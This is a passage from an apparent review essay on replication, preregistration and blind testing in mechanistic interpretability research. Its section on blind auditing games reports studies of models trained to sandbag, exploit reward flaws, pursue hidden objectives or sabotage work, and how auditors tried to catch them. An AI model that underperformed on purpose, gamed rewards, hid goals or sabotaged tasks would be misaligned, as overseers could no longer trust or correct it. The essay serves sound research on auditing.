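| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention had the same kind of effect in both columns. Stander and colleagues correctly predicted the effects on S₅, but their predictions would have come true without cosets. The comparison works like the null models described earlier, and here it was more decisive than the 0% bound. It shows that the interventions could not distinguish the coset mechanism from another one, but doesn't show that the coset explanation is wrong.

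The dispute took about 20 months and produced a better explanation, though for only about half of the networks. Conditions were unusually favourable because the networks were small enough to retrain, the code was public, and the teams were on good terms. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

### Replication and review today

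Interpretability researchers already share a great deal. Anyone can download GPT-2 and the Pythia models, along with public software and collections of sparse autoencoders for studying them. Networks also have an advantage over protein crystals, because a copy of a network is identical to the original. But a re-analyst also needs to know exactly what the first team did. Chen had to reconstruct Neuronpedia's missing marks for much the same reason that crystallographers needed the missing labels for test spots.

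Some researchers are trying to make replication routine. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) mentions Second Look Research, which aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place. It also mentions ARBOR, a project where people post questions about reasoning models, share partial results and look for collaborators.

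Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for continuous review. Researchers would post replications, negative results and small corrections that don't justify a paper, and others could comment on them or continue the work at any time. The community would turn the most useful lessons into guidelines. Software would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and warn the claim's readers if any of these fail.

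They present the dispute over group composition as a reason to do this, and attribute the conflicting conclusions to inconsistent methods. That explains only part of the conflict, since the teams used the same task and architecture, and both found real properties of the neurons. Neither team had explained how the neurons work together. A platform might have helped a third team notice that gap sooner, but filling it still required new research.

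Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform has no users yet, and hope that credit for reviews and partial results will attract some. The Protein Data Bank could refuse structures submitted without data, so it didn't have to rely on goodwill alone. A requirement from journals or conferences would probably work better than a voluntary site.

In *Position*, a second proposal from 2026, Lin and Liu want papers to list the assumptions behind their causal claims, test at least one, and say how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. One such assumption is that a patch does not activate a dormant pathway, which Makelov and colleagues showed could fail. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section for assumptions, although six discussed some. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumed.

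The audit is too limited to show how common the problem is. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. Two people then coded 30 papers, but they saw only the titles, abstracts and basic details. They found no section on assumptions in any of the 30, but an abstract would not normally show whether a paper has one. Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a measure for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders' agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions had a kappa of only 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu also criticize Wang and colleagues for not responding to an objection that Makelov and colleagues raised a year later. The recommendation is still sensible, and following it would take authors little effort.

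### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

In autumn 2026, researchers challenged the usual reason for training sparse autoencoders, that single neurons mix concepts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable on their own, and estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job if we count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In November, Anthropic researchers working separately reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that neurons rarely contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time.

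Part of the disagreement may be about how to count a neuron's concepts. Suppose a neuron activates positively on legal text and negatively on recipes. It mixes two concepts if we count the whole neuron, but not if we count each sign separately. Similarly, a neuron could contribute one concept in one sentence and an unrelated one in the next without ever contributing both at once. The older and newer results can therefore both be correct.

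Earlier researchers studied different models and used different definitions, so we can't assume they saw mixed neurons because they expected to. For example, the "neurons" that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied came from BERT's final summary of a sentence and may behave differently from neurons elsewhere in a network. A fair comparison would apply both ways of counting to the same neurons and text, which is much easier if both sides publish their activations and examples.

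### What a deposit could contain

The following list is a proposal for what interpretability researchers could deposit with a paper, based on what re-analysts in both fields have needed.

| Item | What to deposit | What others could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Every prompt, with its template, random seed and a label for working or held-out data | Repeat the analysis on the same inputs and check for leaks |
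| Exclusions | Every prompt, component and run left out, with the reason | See whether the exclusions favoured the result |
| Activations | The stored values, or a sample of them for a large model | Try other probes and check that a new run matches the old one |
| Code | The exact model, software versions and settings for every run | Repeat the interventions or change one choice at a time |
| Full scores | The score of every component, including those below the cutoff | Try other cutoffs |
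| Failed hypotheses | Each explanation tried, how the researchers tested it and what happened | Judge how many attempts came before the successful one |

Activations from small models are manageable to store. GPT-2 small produces about 56,000 numbers per token, counting the outputs of its heads, the hidden values of its MLPs and the residual stream. At two bytes per number, 1,000 prompts of 20 tokens take up about 2.2 gigabytes. Larger models produce far more, so researchers who study them could instead deposit code that regenerates the activations, plus a sample to confirm that the code works.

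If a company keeps its model's weights private, outsiders have to rely on the stored activations. They can train new probes and sparse autoencoders on them but can't run new ablations, which require the network. The company could partly make up for this by running interventions that outsiders request.

Researchers are less likely to keep failed hypotheses than any other item, but these can change how we read a success. If someone tests 20 false explanations and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A reader who sees only the one that passed can't allow for this. The log would also save others from repeating failures. For example, Alam's hypothesis that response length explains the bias heads had strong support until the four-prompt experiment, and another researcher could easily have the same idea.

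An automatic check at the time of deposit could catch missing labels while the researchers still remember them. It could also rerun the main analysis, repeat it with a few other settings, since circuits vary so much with the settings, and run the method on a network with random weights. The results could go into a short report for referees, like the one that Read and colleagues recommended for protein structures. Percentiles would be harder to provide because few circuits are similar enough in task, model and size for a ranking to mean much, whereas the Protein Data Bank had more than 70,000 structures to compare when Read and colleagues reported.

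## Fixing predictions in advance and hiding the answer from the analyst

A log of failed hypotheses depends on researchers remembering what they expected. The log is more reliable if they write down their predictions before they see any results. Someone else can also hide the right answer from them until they have committed to their own. Both safeguards can reduce confirmation bias because they act on the analyst, but they would not help with phases borrowed from a model.

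### Predictions with a pass mark

To preregister a study, researchers record their hypothesis, the test they will run and what would count as failure before they see the result. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, explain that this separates prediction from "postdiction", in which a researcher changes a hypothesis to fit the data. A postdiction may be true, but the result that suggested it can't also be used to test it. They report that no AI conference or journal required preregistration, and that workshops on it at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021 attracted few papers.

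Some interpretability researchers now fix their predictions in advance. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied language models that make a single sign error in an otherwise correct calculation. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, a direction in the activations and the thresholds for passing, then tested their predictions on 2,253 new cases. Of 29 checks, 23 passed, and they reported the six that failed.

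In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting the chosen direction corrected 13 of 14 new errors in which the model had wrongly written a minus sign during integration by parts. Phi-4's signs were also determined late in the network, and Agarwal and colleagues could locate the decision just as well. But the same intervention had almost no effect. Phi-4 seems to write the sign redundantly across about 15 layers. Without a fixed list of models and tests, a researcher could easily have excluded Phi-4 as an exception and concluded that finding where a model makes a decision is enough to control it.

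Predictions can also fail outright. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) describes a preregistered study of a geometric property of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma, whose result was the reverse of the prediction. Mahale drafted an abstract for each of two possible outcomes before running his analysis of the name-completion task. He had to reject his prediction that descriptions of his circuits would be about as unstable as descriptions of random circuits of the same sizes.

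The rejected prediction also shows that a plan made in advance can commit a researcher to a poor comparison. Across all sizes, Mahale's circuits gave conflicting descriptions more often than random ones, 73.2% of the time versus 67.7%. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component of GPT-2 small, so all the large random circuits had the same description. When he compared circuits of equal size, the random ones were less stable, so the planned comparison alone would have given the wrong impression.

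### Four bars for a two-layer network

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set numerical pass marks, or "bars", for a complete explanation of a small network with two layers and about 104,000 parameters. The network reads strings of three kinds of brackets and reports the current bracket, the nesting depth and whether the string is valid so far. McCann then applied the bars to four more networks, trained from different random starts but with the same input and output weights, to see whether the explanation also fitted them.

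| What the bar measures | Pass mark | Original network | Four retrained networks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Difference in output probabilities (KL divergence) | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 0.00002 to 0.00019 |
| Largest mean squared difference in weights | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured effects of patching | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured effects of ablation | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

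The original network narrowly failed the behaviour criterion and met the other three, but those passes mean very little. McCann had planned to write the algorithm by hand and compile it into a network for comparison. Instead, the "explanation" became an annotated copy of the trained network, so the weights matched by definition.

The planned method for predicting the effects of patches, a fast gradient-based approximation, also failed. Its correlation with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five networks. McCann replaced it with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path between two activations. The total must equal the measured effect, apart from rounding, and McCann says plainly that passing these tests only checks the calculations. Yet the paper calls a change to the training penalty the project's one deviation from the plan, although the explanation,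 the predictor and the number of test samples had also changed.

The retrained networks were a real test of the internal account. Three of the four passed the bar for behaviour, but all four failed the other bars, so the account did not hold across networks with nearly the same outputs. In these networks, the patching and ablation correlations are the same measurement, so they count as one failure. McCann then proposed that the networks represent similar information in rotated coordinates. A sparse autoencoder trained on one network reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess, but after a single fitted rotation it did nearly as well as on its own network. The same correction worked on nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, where it explained 85% to 99% of the variation.

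McCann did not apply the four bars to Pythia, and the rotation hypothesis came from the failures on the small network, so the Pythia result is its first independent support. The hypothesis is also incomplete, because even after a search that included rotations, the weights of the small networks differed by more than 260 times the pass mark.

The Pythia rotations looked completely random, but matched autoencoder features from different copies had an average similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 before any rotation. With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, a feature's best match after a random rotation should have a similarity of only about 0.16. The two findings are hard to reconcile, though McCann treats them as compatible. Starting every autoencoder from the same random numbers, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma Scope, might explain the high similarity.

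### Who can check the date?

Agarwal et al. and Mahale both recorded their plans in git, which keeps a history of changes to files. The record helps honest researchers avoid misremembering what they predicted, but it is weaker evidence for anyone else, because the dates come from the researcher's own computer and the researcher can rewrite the history before publishing it. A public registry keeps a dated copy outside the researcher's control. If the registry also lists plans that never led to a paper, readers can see how many predictions someone made before one succeeded. McCann names no public registry, so "preregistered" in that paper means only that McCann set the thresholds before the analysis.

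Even public registration protects less in interpretability than in medicine. A doctor who registers a trial before treating anyone can't know the outcome. But because GPT-2 has been public since 2019, a researcher can run an ablation on it in minutes, register the result as a prediction, and then run it again. Two remedies seem possible, though neither is established practice. Someone else could hold the test data, as in the sealed test described earlier, or researchers could register predictions about a model whose weights the developer has not yet released.

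### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can also build a network around a chosen mechanism and test whether an analyst who hasn't been told what it is can find it. Published circuits are a less reliable test, because an analyst who disagrees with one might be right. Geng and colleagues found that the published docstring circuit gave the full model's answer on only 34% of new prompts, and that three of four automatic search methods found circuits of the same size that did slightly better on average.

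Tracr (Lindner and colleagues, 2023) solves this by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer. Its networks have very unnatural weights, so the later benchmark InterpBench retrains them to look more like ordinary networks while keeping the same circuits. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of the components in 84 of these networks and asked AI agents to work out what each component does.

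Each agent observed a component, proposed a function and tested the proposal with interventions. It saw the list of five possible roles only after it had finished forming hypotheses, so the list could not influence them. The best model at assigning roles got 79% of components right, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. The best model at identifying tasks got 83% right. The agents' first hypotheses were usually sensible, and more of the failures came later, from incomplete tests or code that didn't run.

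These networks are much simpler than the ones researchers want to understand. Their circuits have fewer than two components on average, compared with 26 heads in the name-completion circuit. The retraining also penalizes any contribution outside the circuit. That makes the answer key reliable, but it discourages the backup heads that complicated the analysis of GPT-2 small, so an agent could do well here and still miss them in other models.

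*Pando* (2026) uses a different kind of planted answer, a decision tree that determines how a model behaves. The researchers control whether the model learns to give true explanations, false ones or none, and they limit the number of questions an analyst can ask. They can then check whether tools for examining the model's internals help more than questioning it.

### Blind auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another tries to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams in a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues discovered a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. Some did so partly by inspecting sparse autoencoder features.

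Auditors who know that something is hidden may be too ready to find it, so later games included harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave a team of three or four people five models. Two were trained to sandbag, which means to underperform deliberately, on some tests. The other three had odd habits that did not affect their scores. To win, the team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagging model and at 50% or less for each harmless one. The team missed one sandbagging model and accused all three harmless ones.

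Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, got a better result on an easier task. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to evade detection. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations with each model. One of the researchers, who did not know which models were which, then had two hours to review the agent's reports.

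| Game | Analyst | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | Four teams | One altered model | Three teams found it |
| Sandbagging, no training allowed | One team, 160 person-hours | Two altered, three harmless | 1 of 5 correct |
| Sandbagging, training allowed | The same team, 80 more hours | The same five | 2 of 5 correct |
| Open sabotage | One researcher and an agent, two hours | Three altered, two harmless | 5 of 5 correct |

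With only five models, chance has a large effect. Someone flipping a coin for each model would get one or none right 19% of the time and all five right 3% of the time. The sandbagging team clearly failed, but its score doesn't show that its methods were worse than guessing.

The agent in the sabotage game flagged only one of the three saboteurs in its overall report. It had written summaries of incriminating conversations with the other two, but these got lost among thousands of others. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores. Aggregation hid the evidence, much as an average faithfulness score can hide errors on individual inputs.

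In the sandbagging game, probes for deception correctly flagged one model but also reacted to the harmless models' odd habits. Training a model on a single correct answer worked better, restoring full performance in both sandbagging models, although it sometimes improved harmless ones too. Other techniques looked promising once the team knew the answers, but Taylor and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that they could have won with them. Hints cause a similar problem. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), one method always picked the compromised model from a pair, but it relied on hints from the people who had trained that model.

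Human auditors can't repeat an audit blind once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent audit 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second model writes many opening passages for the audited model to continue.

Tools that look inside the model were less useful. On the group of models where they helped most, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, and on the models with stronger training against confession they slightly reduced it. In one case, sparse autoencoders helped the agent find a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, but two tools that only prompt the model reached 15.

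These success rates are generous in that the agent could make ten guesses and every model had something to find. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor that didn't know the answer rarely cleared unaltered models, which had nothing to hide, when the prompt forbade the models from denying that they had a goal. The auditor usually settled on a vague, harmless-sounding goal that would fit almost any model.

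### Do planted behaviours resemble learned ones?

Success in these games would mean less if the behaviours researchers plant are unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 altered models with their originals on random web text. The average difference in activations over the first five tokens was often enough to reveal the subject of the extra training. In a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, activations on unrelated text showed traces of cookery. An agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models.

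The traces probably arose because every training example shared a subject, so the model learned a constant bias towards it. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but sometimes made the model learn the behaviour less well.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models. They adjusted the training so that the models showed each behaviour about equally often, because a stronger behaviour would be easier to detect whatever the training method. How easily the tools revealed the behaviour still varied greatly with the method. Behaviours mixed into the model's normal training data were often harder to find than ones added afterwards, and behaviours copied from another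 model's outputs were usually much harder.

Their scoring also shows why it matters who has the answer. For two tools, one language model guessed the behaviour from the tool's output, and a second model, which had been given the answer, graded the guess. For the other two, the grader looked for relevant words directly in the output. A grader looking for "pasta" will notice it in a list of 100 words, but an auditor who doesn't know the answer may miss it.

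Researchers don't know which kind of planted behaviour is most like those a model learns by itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help in an auditing game also help with natural behaviours. For now, a tool that fails on easy planted behaviours is probably not worth relying on, but succeeding on them is only a preliminary test.

### When the analyst has read the paper

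Hiding the answer from an AI agent is difficult if the answer was in its training data. As noted earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 could list the name-completion circuit from memory. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reports that the agent could also make a plausible guess at the mechanism of another circuit, which tracks objects in boxes, without any sign that it remembered the paper. Recall and informed guessing are both hard to spot in a finished report, because most of the agent's explanations didn't use the original papers' terms and its answers contained mistakes even where it knew the published result.

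To separate recall from discovery, the researchers asked the model what it could recall and mixed random results into its experimental ones, as described earlier. They also scored the agent's groupings of heads from −1 to 1 by how interchangeable the heads in each group were. For name completion, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. This score doesn't require an answer key, but an agent that reproduced the published groups from memory would still do well on it. Khan and colleagues instead left the name-completion tasks out of their benchmark.

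Another option, proposed here, is to renumber the heads. Swapping the positions of two heads in the same layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes. If researchers shuffled all 12 heads in each layer of GPT-2 small, a head would keep its old number only one time in 12, so an agent relying on memorized numbers would usually be wrong. The agent could still remember that name movers exist and look for them, with the same expectation as a human who had read the paper.

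An agent may also find the answer in the software. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a blinded test in which GPT-6 Astra looked for planted flaws in medical models. The researchers kept error messages from revealing the code that added the flaw, and checked that flawed and sound models returned answers in the same form. They also recorded every call the agent made and read the ones that tried to inspect the software instead of querying the model. Interpretability agents have to see activations, so they need more access than this and have more places to find a clue.

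### Room for surprises

A common objection to preregistration is that early research needs freedom. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers because they followed up an ablation that had much less effect than they expected. If they had registered a three-step mechanism and run only the planned tests, they might have missed these heads. Preregistration also takes effort. Researchers in a survey cited by Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams said it caused stress and made projects longer, although they still recommended it overall.

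The usual reply is that a plan limits only what researchers can call confirmed, and they can still explore and report whatever else they find. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of intermediate values in language models' calculations, applies this distinction in a table that gives the status of each analysis. For some analyses, the researchers fixed thresholds before the run. They added others later, but wrote down how they would interpret each result before seeing it. The table also marks exploratory analyses and pilots, so readers can weigh each result accordingly.

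How strictly to treat changes is less clear. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which is about language models but not their internals, follows a rule that any recorded deviation makes every claim in the study "descriptive only". The rule is easy to apply, but it gives researchers a reason not to record small deviations. Chen instead lists each change and when it happened. For example, Chen threw out one set of test passages before scoring any of them, because the strongest activations clustered near the ends. Mahale similarly logs whether he made each change before or after seeing the affected result. Recording the timing of changes seems better, because a change made without knowing the result can't have been an attempt to improve it.

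The objection is also weaker in interpretability than in fields where data are expensive. Researchers can explore freely on one set of prompts, write down what they expect, and generate new prompts to test it, as Agarwal and colleagues did with their two batches. The objection is strongest for claims about a single trained network, since there may be no second copy in which to look for the same heads. Researchers can still predict the effects of interventions they haven't tried, but for a circuit as heavily studied as the one for name completion, there are few interventions that nobody has tried.
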